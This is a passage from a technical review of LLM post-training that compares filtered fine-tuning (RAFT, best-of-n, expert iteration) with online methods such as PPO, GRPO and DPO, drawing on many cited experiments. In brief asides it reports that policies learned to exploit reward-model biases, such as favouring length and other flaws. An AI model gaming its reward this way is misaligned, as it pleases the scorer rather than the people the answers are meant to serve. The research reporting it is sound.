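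The weak result for filtering is odd because the model learned from answers selected by best-of-16 sampling, which won 51% of comparisons when the researchers used it to answer the test instructions. Fine-tuning on the selected answers lost most of that gain. Dubois and colleagues concluded that training the improvement into a model isn't straightforward, and that this may be why more complex algorithms like PPO are useful.

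Part of the reason is probably that best-of-n still uses the reward model at inference time, so it can select a good answer to a new instruction even if the policy generates one only occasionally. The fine-tuned model has to generate a good answer on the first attempt. It was trained on one selected answer per instruction, without the rejected answers that would show what made the selected one better.

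Answer lengths also suggest that the model learned only part of the pattern. SFT answers averaged 278 characters and best-of-16 answers 565. The model fine-tuned on best-of-16 answers averaged 458, 63% of the way from the first figure to the second. More data or more rounds might have closed more of the gap. In translation, Gulcehre and colleagues got a large gain from a second round of sampling, which Dubois and colleagues' main comparison didn't include.

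Length may also explain part of PPO's win. After 40 updates on human feedback, PPO's answers averaged 683 characters, nearly two and a half times the SFT average, and the human judges preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. SFT, filtering, best-of-16 and PPO rank in the same order by length as by win rate.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because the model fine-tuned on the preferred answer in each pair wrote longer answers than the SFT model (371 characters) and won less often. But longer answers weren't necessarily more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model replied in one sentence that the German people did, while the PPO model gave a short history of the city that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as its mayor. Dubois and colleagues said it was unclear whether any of their methods had improved the models' knowledge or faithfulness to facts.

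### The same loss with online and offline samples

PPO and filtering differ in many ways at once, so AlpacaFarm can't show which difference matters. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of sampling by using the same loss for online and offline training. The loss was IPO, which trains the policy to favour the better of two answers by a fixed margin, relative to the SFT model. The offline runs used pairs from a fixed dataset. In the online runs, the current policy generated both answers and a preference model (a reward model that compares two answers directly) picked the better one.

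They used four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement and relabelled all the pairs. The researchers used these labels for offline training and to train the smaller preference model for the online runs, so both kinds of training started from the same information.

As they move further from the SFT model, policies tend to improve and then get worse, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. The online policies generally did better at a given divergence, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Online training had this advantage even though the researchers tried only one setting for it and many for offline training.

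They then tested five possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of answers | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on chatbot conversations |
| The answers in the fixed dataset are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than SFT |
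| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy on the dataset's pairs with the quality of its answers | Offline policies were more accurate but wrote worse answers |
| The fault lies in losses that contrast two answers | Use SFT on the better answer in each pair | The gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The policies are too small | Increase them from 770 million to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

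The shuffling test separates the effect of the data's content from the effect of its timing. Without shuffling, the offline run repeats the online run exactly, because it trains on the same pairs in the same order. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling made the policy worse. IPO seems to need pairs that resemble the policy's current outputs.

The test with SFT on the better answer, which is the closest to filtered fine-tuning, gave a different result. Training on shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as the online run itself. When a policy learns only from winning answers, whether the data includes those answers seems to matter more than when they appear in training. This is encouraging for expert iteration, although the policy still needs some way to produce the better answers.

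Tang and colleagues' main result isn't evidence against filtered fine-tuning, because their offline runs used fixed preference pairs rather than high-scoring samples from the model. They also say that an offline algorithm with regularly refreshed data is effectively online.

Lanchantin and colleagues made a more relevant comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own answers. For chat, a reward model chose the best and worst answer to each prompt, and for maths, a verifier separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Their DPO runs differed only in how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the answers. In the offline run, the original model generated all of them.

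| Training method | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | ArenaHard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| DPO, copy updated every step | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

MATH500 is a set of maths problems, and the other two tests use GPT-4o to judge chat answers. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length, which matters because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores and the online policies learned to write them.

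All the methods here had the same source of rewards, but offline training still did much worse, especially on chat. Fresh answers clearly helped, but they didn't need to be completely fresh, since a policy that learned from answers up to ten steps old did almost as well on two of the three tests as one that learned from fresh answers. The experiment doesn't test filtered fine-tuning, though, because DPO also learns from the worse answer in each pair and can behave badly when those answers are old.

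Online training doesn't always outperform offline training. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared offline and online DPO using the same reward model and 16 answers per prompt. Offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases.

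### Why a reward model helps when it adds no information

The reward model learns from the same human preferences that DPO uses directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, argue that this makes it puzzling that online training with a reward model works better than training on the preferences themselves. Training a reward model can lose information about those preferences but can't add any. Sampling new answers adds none either, because the reward model labels them and no person does.

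Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then finding its best policy gives the same result as fitting a policy directly to the preference pairs. Any policy implies a way of scoring answers, namely the sum of the log probabilities of their tokens. The proof assumes that reward models can represent exactly the scoring functions that policies imply, and that training always finds the optimum. Both procedures then find the scoring function that makes people's actual choices most probable, whether a reward model or a policy represents it. With a KL penalty and some further assumptions, the same argument shows that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy.

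In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that online training worked better. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO with identical settings offline and online. The offline policy learned from human preference pairs. For the online policy, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same pairs, and ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all of the preference data or only a fraction of it. Online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human labels.

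The researchers then tested several explanations for the gap. A better KL penalty couldn't account for it, because both policies had the same one. If the gap came from extra samples making optimization easier, using nearly three times as many prompts should have helped, but it made almost no difference. The gain also didn't depend on training the reward model on varied data, since online training still improved the offline policy when all the pairs came from the SFT model.

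Swamy and colleagues trained reward models and policies on the same preference pairs, starting from the same SFT model, and the reward models predicted preferences more accurately on new pairs. They also chose better responses in best-of-n sampling. This helps explain why online training works, but leaves open why a reward model should learn more from the same data.

They argue that judging an answer can be simpler than writing one, and call this difference the *generation-verification gap*. They illustrate it with a maze. A few examples can be enough to learn how to judge a route, because it only has to reach the exit without passing through a wall. But a policy that finds the way out from anywhere has to learn which direction to take at every point. On this view, the preference data is enough to learn a fairly simple reward model but not a good policy directly. Training with the reward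 model narrows the search to policies that are optimal under some simple rule for judging.

Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. The researchers predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where judging and writing are about equally hard. When they asked for summaries only two words long, online training improved the win rate by at most about one point.

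They also tried replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary matches the wording of one written by a person. Online training gave no improvement. They attribute this to the fact that scoring summaries accurately would require having the human summary, and a model that had it could just output it. But this test is less convincing than the one with two-word summaries, because the reward model had no access to the human summaries for new posts. It may just have been inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help under any theory.

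The generation-verification gap, the idea that judging is easier to learn than writing, is a good argument for training a reward model. But filtered fine-tuning also uses a reward model and would benefit too, so the gap is only a weak argument for choosing online reinforcement learning over it.

Swamy and colleagues call their training online, but it is close to filtering. They sampled one batch of 25 answers per prompt, ranked them, and trained on the result without sampling again as the policy changed. This is similar to RSO, and differs from RAFT mainly in that the policy also learned from the worst answer.

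Swamy and colleagues' theory leaves room for an advantage from online reinforcement learning. It assumes that training finds the best policy for the reward model, and one round of filtering may stop well short of that. AlpacaFarm's results fit this, as does Chaudhry's finding that GRPO beat filtering even after three rounds. If so, the advantage comes from optimizing the reward more thoroughly rather than from the gap between judging and writing.

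### Coverage

Theorists often explain the value of online data in terms of *coverage*, how well the training data represents the answers a good policy would give. Song and colleagues measure it by the largest ratio between an answer's probability under a policy of interest and its probability under the source of the data. If a good policy gives an answer a probability of 10% and the source gives it 0.01%, the largest ratio is at least 1,000 and coverage is poor.

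"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" proves that DPO and IPO can fail unless the data covers every possible policy, including bad ones, while online reinforcement learning only needs coverage of policies close to the SFT model. For example, suppose the SFT model gives answer C one time in a thousand and otherwise gives A or B with equal probability. The preference data compares only A and B, and people prefer A two-thirds of the time. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a model that keeps the right ratio but almost always answers C can still minimize it. Online reinforcement learning samples answers from the model during training and penalizes divergence from the SFT model on those samples, which discourages the shift to C.

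| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL divergence from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Policy 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 4.2 |

Both policies have the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on how the policy has changed the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, which is 2 to 1 in both cases. But the second policy usually answers with C, which no one has judged. Online reinforcement learning would sample C and apply a large KL penalty because its probability had risen 700-fold.

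Song and colleagues used this idea to improve DPO. Their method, HyPO, keeps the offline preference pairs but samples new answers to measure the KL divergence. It beat ordinary DPO on Reddit summaries and stayed closer to the SFT model. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage plays a part but note that adding such a KL penalty doesn't completely close the gap with online training.

Filtered fine-tuning avoids DPO's problem with answer C. SFT makes the kept answers more likely, and nothing in its loss favors moving most of the probability to an answer outside the data. But filtering can't keep a good answer that doesn't appear in the policy's samples. If the policy writes a certain kind of good answer once in a thousand samples on average, 16 samples have a 1.6% chance of including one, and 1,024 samples have a 64% chance.

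In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) proved that when the starting model has good enough coverage, fine-tuning on best-of-n answers is optimal in a worst-case sense, and reinforcement learning does about equally well. Reinforcement learning can do better when coverage is poor, but only if it deliberately explores unfamiliar answers. Standard PPO and GRPO sample from the policy, so this advantage doesn't automatically apply to them. A version of filtering that varies how many answers it samples also gets around the worst-case limit. The theory uses the model's own confidence as the reward, so it bears only indirectly on learning from human preferences.

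Repeated sampling can improve coverage without any special exploration. Suppose the first round of training makes that rare good answer ten times as likely. The next 16 draws then have a 15% chance of including one, and the chance grows as training continues. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse this effect for DPO. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the number of comparisons needed to get within a distance ε of the ideal policy is:

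- offline, from the starting policy only: C/ε²
- with new answers from the latest policy each round: the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε)

C is large when the starting policy covers the ideal policy poorly, and R is a limit on how far apart the two policies can be. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, offline training needs 100,000 comparisons and repeated sampling needs about 3,900. Poor coverage raises the number of comparisons needed throughout offline training, but mainly at the start of repeated sampling. Both methods still need a first batch of about C comparisons, so online sampling can't fix a starting policy that almost never writes a good answer.

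The proof assumes a simple mathematical form for the policy and accurate preference labels in every round. If a flawed reward model supplies the labels, the policy converges to fit that model's scores rather than the true preferences.

Kim and colleagues also tested the idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a fixed reward model. Three passes of DPO over answers from the original model raised its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 32.0% to 41.3%. Sampling new answers before each of three rounds raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. With a related method that measured distance from the previous round's policy, the win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. This fits Xiong and colleagues' warning that small policy changes add up if the reference policy changes too.

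These gains came from a few large rounds of sampling, on the same schedule as expert iteration, so they support refreshing the data but don't show that a developer has to do it at every step. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), online preference training is also limited mainly to reshaping what a model already does, because it can learn only from answers the model produces.

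## The view that the two differ only in degree

Expert iteration, which fine-tunes a policy on its own filtered answers, becomes an online method when its rounds are shortened until new answers are sampled after every training step. If a verifier marks each answer right or wrong, the average update is the same as REINFORCE's. On this view, the two approaches are different settings of a single algorithm, and the practical questions are how old the samples can get and what to do with the rejected ones.

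### Why the gradients match

Suppose a verifier gives every correct answer a reward r of 1 and every wrong answer 0. SFT on an accepted answer moves the policy's weights along the gradient of log π(y|x), the direction that makes the answer more likely. Filtered fine-tuning ignores rejected answers, which is the same as multiplying their gradients by 0. Averaged over all the samples, its update is

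average of r × gradient of log π(y|x)

This is also REINFORCE's update without a baseline. For this reason, *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes RAFT as a special case of REINFORCE. If the samples come from the current policy, the expected update is the gradient of p, the policy's chance of answering the prompt correctly.

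Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, even though the policy then also trains on its wrong answers. Suppose a policy chooses among four answers with equal probability and only A is correct. The policy computes these probabilities from an adjustable score for each answer, called a logit. In units of the learning rate, training on A with a weight of 1 raises A's logit by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25, while training on B with a weight of 1 would lower A's logit by 0.25.

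| Answer drawn | Weight, filtering | Change in A's logit | Weight, baseline of 0.25 | Change in A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.75 | 0.75 | +0.5625 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.0625 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.0625 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.0625 |
| Average | | +0.1875 | | +0.1875 |

Filtering makes wrong answers less likely without training on them, because the probabilities add up to 1. Using a baseline spreads the same average update over all the draws, while filtering makes no update from the three in four it rejects. With fresh samples and 0/1 rewards, training on the rejected answers therefore changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. The noise can still matter a lot, because a training run follows one sequence of updates, not the average of many.

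### What breaks the equality

Developers usually take more than one step on each batch, and from the second step onwards the answers come from an older policy. To keep matching REINFORCE, they would have to multiply each answer's gradient by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the policy that generated it. Plain SFT omits this correction, so it pulls the policy towards a fixed target, the old policy restricted to its correct answers.

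Yao and colleagues interpret this as expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for problems with a hidden variable, which here is the reasoning that leads to the correct answer. Sampling and filtering estimate which lines of reasoning reach that answer, and fine-tuning then makes them more likely.

Old samples also undermine the argument about baselines. Subtracting the same amount from every sampled answer's reward has no net effect only if the answers appear in the batch as often as the current policy would write them. With old samples, the subtraction pushes the policy away from whatever the earlier policy wrote. SFT on accepted answers can raise their probability no higher than 1, but training against rejected answers can lower the logarithm of their probability without limit.

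Best-of-K selection changes how much weight each answer gets in the update, even when the samples are fresh. RAFT's average update is the same as REINFORCE's, except that the selection factor K × F^(K−1) replaces the reward, where F is the fraction of the policy's answers that score lower. An answer's weight therefore depends only on its rank.

Averaging over only the accepted answers to each prompt, instead of all its samples, also changes the gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proves that this replaces the gradient of p, the probability that a sample is accepted, with an approximation to the gradient of log p, which is the gradient of p divided by p. Maximizing log p is maximum likelihood, the usual objective of supervised training. With N samples per prompt, the averaging multiplies the gradient of p by (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p, which approaches 1/p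 as N grows. Keeping one random accepted answer per prompt has the same expected effect.

The table shows how strongly each method weights the gradient of p for prompts of different difficulty.

| Chance of a correct answer | REINFORCE | Average over accepted answers, 8 samples | Maximum likelihood | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 7.7 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 25% | 1 | 3.6 | 4 | 2.3 |
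| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Averaging over each prompt's accepted answers gives more weight to hard prompts. The version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation gives more weight to both very hard and very easy prompts. Pooling the accepted answers to all prompts and weighting each answer equally instead gives roughly the same weighting as REINFORCE, because easy prompts supply more of those answers.

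Yao and colleagues see this tilt towards easy prompts as a weakness of ordinary RAFT, which samples the same number of answers to every prompt. Their version estimates each prompt's acceptance rate and the size of its gradients, then divides the samples among prompts to make the updates less noisy. It converged two to four times as fast as ordinary RAFT on mathematics, and the same change helped GRPO.

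Averaging over accepted answers can also be done in online training. Tajwar and colleagues did this, adding a baseline to reduce noise, and their method beat GRPO on all the models and tasks they tried. But a small number of samples still limits what the policy can learn from hard prompts. *SERA* (2026) derives that, with eight samples, a prompt the policy solves 1% of the time gets about 7% of its full maximum-likelihood gradient under this method, while one it solves half the time gets 99%. *SERA* therefore moves samples from easy prompts to hard ones.

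### One correct answer in four

If the policy writes four answers to a prompt and one is correct, filtering weights them 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO weights the correct one 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formula for a group in which a fraction p is correct:

weight of a correct answer = √((1 − p) / p)

weight of a wrong answer = −√(p / (1 − p))

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) had already derived the same weights in terms of the policy's chance of success. The table compares them with the weights used by filtering and by a simple version of REINFORCE that rewards correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with −1. Each cell gives the weight of a correct answer, then the weight of a wrong one.

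| Correct answers out of four | Filtering | REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; 0 | none; −1 | none; 0 |
| 1 | 1; 0 | 1; −1 | 1.73; −0.58 |
| 2 | 1; 0 | 1; −1 | 1; −1 |
| 3 | 1; 0 | 1; −1 | 0.58; −1.73 |
| 4 | 1; none | 1; none | 0; none |

GRPO gives more weight to rare successes and rare failures, and it ignores prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Filtering ignores only prompts whose answers are all wrong.

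*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) rewrites GRPO in a way that makes its relation to filtering clearer. For each prompt, GRPO's objective is

√(p(1 − p)) × (average over accepted answers − average over rejected answers)

Without clipping, GRPO is fine-tuning on accepted answers minus fine-tuning on rejected ones, with a weight for each prompt. With fresh samples, the share of the average update that comes from rejected answers is therefore p, the probability that the policy solves the prompt. That share is 25% for a prompt the policy solves a quarter of the time and 90% for one it solves nine times in ten. Filtering out rejected answers still moves the policy in the right direction on average, but it discards more of the informative samples as the policy improves.

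### RAFT, RAFT++ and Reinforce-Rej

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much the rejected answers matter. They trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 maths problems, using a verifier to check the final answers. In each iteration, the policy wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems and trained on them in mini-batches of 512. They tuned every algorithm's settings and measured average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, sampling 16 answers to each test problem.

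| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not reported |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT almost matched PPO on the Qwen model and beat REINFORCE on the Llama model, although it never trained on a wrong answer. RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models.

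RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. Multiplying each token's gradient by the ratio corrects for the sample having been generated by an earlier version of the model, and clipping stops training from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by about 20%. Using the ratio without clipping gave worse results than ordinary RAFT, probably because a token that has become more likely also gets a larger gradient, which makes it more likely still.

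These results are good evidence that a policy can learn most of what it needs from its accepted answers, but weaker evidence for filtered fine-tuning as developers usually run it. Here, RAFT sampled new answers every iteration, so it was close to an online method. The experiment compares ways of weighting nearly fresh samples and doesn't test whether one large batch would have done as well.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, then slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong, Yao and colleagues connect the slowdown to the policy's *entropy*, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++. A policy with low entropy keeps writing similar solutions, so it has little chance of finding better ones.

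How each method handles easy prompts may explain some of this. When all four sampled answers are correct, GRPO makes no update, but RAFT++ makes those four more likely and correct answers that the policy didn't sample less likely. Over many prompts, this could narrow the range of solutions even though none is better than another. An experiment on the Llama model supports the link between entropy and the slowdown. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability, kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++'s later results.

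The researchers also tried to find out why GRPO beats REINFORCE. They started from REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 and changed one thing at a time. Removing prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong helped most, while removing prompts whose answers were all correct did little. Removing both kinds gives Reinforce-Rej, which matched GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing.

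Prompts for which no sampled answer is correct harm training because they add a lot of noise. Lowering the probability of four wrong answers raises the probability of other answers, but if the policy almost never solves the problem, nearly all of those are wrong too. Tajwar and colleagues likewise found that their method worked better when they skipped such prompts.

However, one result doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting each prompt's average reward also gives a weight of 0 to every answer for prompts whose answers are all wrong, so it should have helped as much as removing those prompts. Xiong, Yao and colleagues found that it increased the KL divergence without improving the reward.

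Reinforce-Rej did badly in a later test. In *Learning-Zone Energy*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on a standard set of competition problems. They compared several ways of choosing prompts against a baseline of online reinforcement learning on all the problems. The scores are averages over three other maths benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all prompts | 0.326 | 0.475 |
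| Reinforce-Rej | 0.294 | 0.425 |
| RAFT | 0.330 | 0.376 |
| Learning-Zone Energy | 0.379 | 0.500 |

Reinforce-Rej did worse than the baseline on both models. RAFT tied with the baseline on the smaller model but was about ten points behind on the larger one. (Its figure for the 7B model is the mean of its three benchmark scores, since the published average doesn't match them.)

The two groups may not have tested the same algorithm. Cui and colleagues describe Reinforce-Rej as permanently removing a prompt the first time its answers are all correct or all wrong. Xiong, Yao and colleagues describe filtering prompts throughout training, but don't say that rejection is permanent. Permanent removal would be much more harmful, because a prompt that is too hard at the start may become useful after a few hundred steps. The method that did best here recalculates each prompt's usefulness at every step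 and favours prompts with a success rate near 50%.

Two of the three benchmarks are small sets of competition problems, so their scores are noisy. But on the third, Reinforce-Rej's accuracy with the 7B model fell from 0.448 to 0.351, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

Experiments with small models give further evidence that rejected answers help. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school maths problems, with eight answers per problem. One variant of GRPO set all negative advantages to zero. Another, called RGRA, kept the negative advantages but removed the probability ratios and clipping. The table shows average accuracy on five English maths benchmarks.

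| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| REINFORCE on raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |
| RGRA | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |

Negative feedback was essential only for the smallest model, which scored 19.8 before training and got worse when it learned only from above-average answers. Leaving it out lowered the other two models' scores by less than two points, so the researchers' conclusion that negative feedback is essential does not hold for them.

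RAFT's collapse on the smallest model may also have a simpler cause. The reward included 0.1 points for correct formatting, and RAFT kept the highest-ranked answer to each problem. When all eight answers were wrong, it would have trained on a correctly formatted wrong answer. A developer can avoid this by discarding problems for which every answer is wrong.

RGRA scored 1.2 to 7.4 points higher than REINFORCE, which shows how much noise matters. Raw rewards were never negative, so REINFORCE could only raise the probability of the answers it sampled. RGRA subtracted the group's average reward and divided by its standard deviation. This changes how much each prompt counts but not the average direction of that prompt's update.

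### How often to refresh the samples

A developer can choose how often to refresh the samples, from using a single batch for the whole run to generating a new one at every step. In the DPO experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, occasional refreshing gave almost all the benefit of online sampling on maths. Refreshing every 100 steps gave 58.9% accuracy on MATH500, level with refreshing at every step.

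Chat needed fresher samples than maths. Training was unstable with a refresh every 100 steps, and 32 steps already covered the whole set of 1,000 chat prompts. Refreshing every five steps instead of every ten raised the ArenaHard score from 43.0 to 49.8, close to the score from refreshing at every step. The maths and chat runs also used different settings, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

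DPO learns from accepted and rejected answers together. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) help to separate the effects of the two in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* They trained five models on maths for 4,096 updates, refreshing the samples either every four updates, as is common for GRPO, or every 1,024. The longer interval means only four rounds of sampling, much like expert iteration. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, with their modified method, μ-GRPO, in the last column.

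| Model | GRPO, every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

Ordinary GRPO scores four to nine points lower when it trains on old samples, partly because of clipping. As the policy moves away from the one that wrote the answers, more tokens have probability ratios outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2, and GRPO stops learning from them. When Tian and colleagues widened the range to between 0 and 5, the policy learned quickly but later collapsed.

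They traced the collapse to rejected answers. Training kept lowering the probability of the tokens in these answers until some were less than a ten-thousandth as likely as when the policy wrote them. The current policy would then almost never produce the text up to that point, but GRPO kept training on the tokens that followed. Its calculation uses only each token's probability given the preceding text and doesn't account for how unlikely that text has become.

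Tests that removed different parts of the rejected answers confirmed this. Removing only the extremely unlikely tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did. μ-GRPO keeps the wide clipping range and drops any rejected answer that contains an extremely unlikely token. It matched or beat ordinary GRPO with frequent refreshes on four of the five models.

This suggests that old samples are harmful mainly because of the rejected answers, as the argument about baselines predicts. Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment supports this, since shuffling hurt IPO but made little difference to SFT on the better answers. Filtered fine-tuning can therefore go longer without fresh samples than methods that lower the probability of rejected answers, but it doesn't use the information in those answers.

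Old samples still have a drawback even when training is stable. Tian and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 4,096 and varied the number of sampling rounds for μ-GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Rounds of sampling | Updates per round | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 46.1 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 45.7 |

Going from one round to four gained 2.3 points, and going from four to eight gained nothing. The best interval probably depends on how fast the policy changes, so these results may not hold for other learning rates or tasks. But they make a sharp distinction between offline and online training hard to defend, at least for maths problems with a verifier.

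### Pipelines that use both

Developers have combined the two approaches since 2023. Meta's report on its Llama 2 chat models describes several rounds of RLHF. The early rounds used only rejection sampling fine-tuning, Meta's name for filtered fine-tuning. Meta later applied PPO to the resulting model. Training for PhysProver, the physics theorem prover from 2026, followed the same order, with RAFT first and then GRPO.

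DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes a recipe that alternates between supervised fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning. The developers first fine-tuned a model on a small set of long worked solutions and trained it online with GRPO. They then transferred the resulting policy's best answers to a fresh model by sampling from the policy, keeping the good answers and fine-tuning the original base model on them, together with data for other tasks. A final stage of reinforcement learning followed.

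When reinforcement learning comes last, the offline stage has to be judged by the final result, which its own test score can predict poorly. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on correct solutions to logic puzzles using a range of loss functions, then gave each model the same GRPO training, which substantially changed their ranking. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a loss that trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability gave the best score after fine-tuning. After GRPO, the model trained with that loss scored lowest, behind the one that started from ordinary SFT.

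Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the training data and the policy. The larger Qwen3-8B wrote the roughly 100,000 solutions, and some of its reasoning takes paths that the policy would rarely follow to the end. Once online training starts, the policy learns only from its own answers and seldom revisits those paths.

The proposed remedy, PEAR, weights each token during fine-tuning by how likely the rest of the solution is under the model being trained, relative to the model that wrote it. If the rest is ten times less likely under the model being trained, the token gets about a tenth of the weight, within fixed limits. The benefit after GRPO was large on a different set of puzzles.

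| Model | GRPO only | SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

GRPO did far worse without the offline stage. Replacing half of the correct solutions with failed ones, and training the model away from the failed ones, further improved results on the original puzzles. So rejected answers can be useful offline too, if the training limits how strongly it pushes the model away from them.

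A policy fine-tuned on its own filtered answers should suffer less from this mismatch, because it generated them. It could still be a poor starting point for GRPO, which would have little to compare if filtering has narrowed the policy's range of solutions.

In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) combine the approaches more closely by using offline filtering to decide where online training should start. They first have the policy write many programs for each coding problem, and they score each program by the share of tests it passes. They drop problems on which the scores hardly vary. For problems with at least one good program, they cut the best one off after a few lines and add the fragment to the prompt. The policy then writes the rest of the program, and they use GRPO to train it on the results.

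The fragment serves only to make the policy more likely to succeed, so that a hard problem produces some correct answers to learn from. The policy never imitates the stored program. The method favours short fragments, which leave more of the program for the policy to work out.

After two rounds on Qwen3-8B, the average score on six coding benchmarks was 0.655, compared with 0.590 for GRPO and 0.526 for an offline method that filtered samples and trained on them with DPO. The largest gain over GRPO was on the 500 programming problems in APPS-500, from 0.403 to 0.565. In a shorter controlled run on the same problems, GRPO scored 0.180. Filtering the problems raised this to 0.193, adding fragments without filtering raised it to 0.190, and doing both raised it to 0.207. When Zhoubian and colleagues cut the programs at uniformly random points instead of favouring early ones, the score fell to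 0.187.

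## Compute and memory cost

Filtered fine-tuning needs less memory than PPO but usually takes more computation per prompt, because it generates many answers and trains on only a few. Whether it is cheaper overall, as its reputation suggests, depends mostly on how often developers reuse those answers and how fully each method uses its hardware. Online systems have become much better at using their hardware since 2024.

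### Counting the operations

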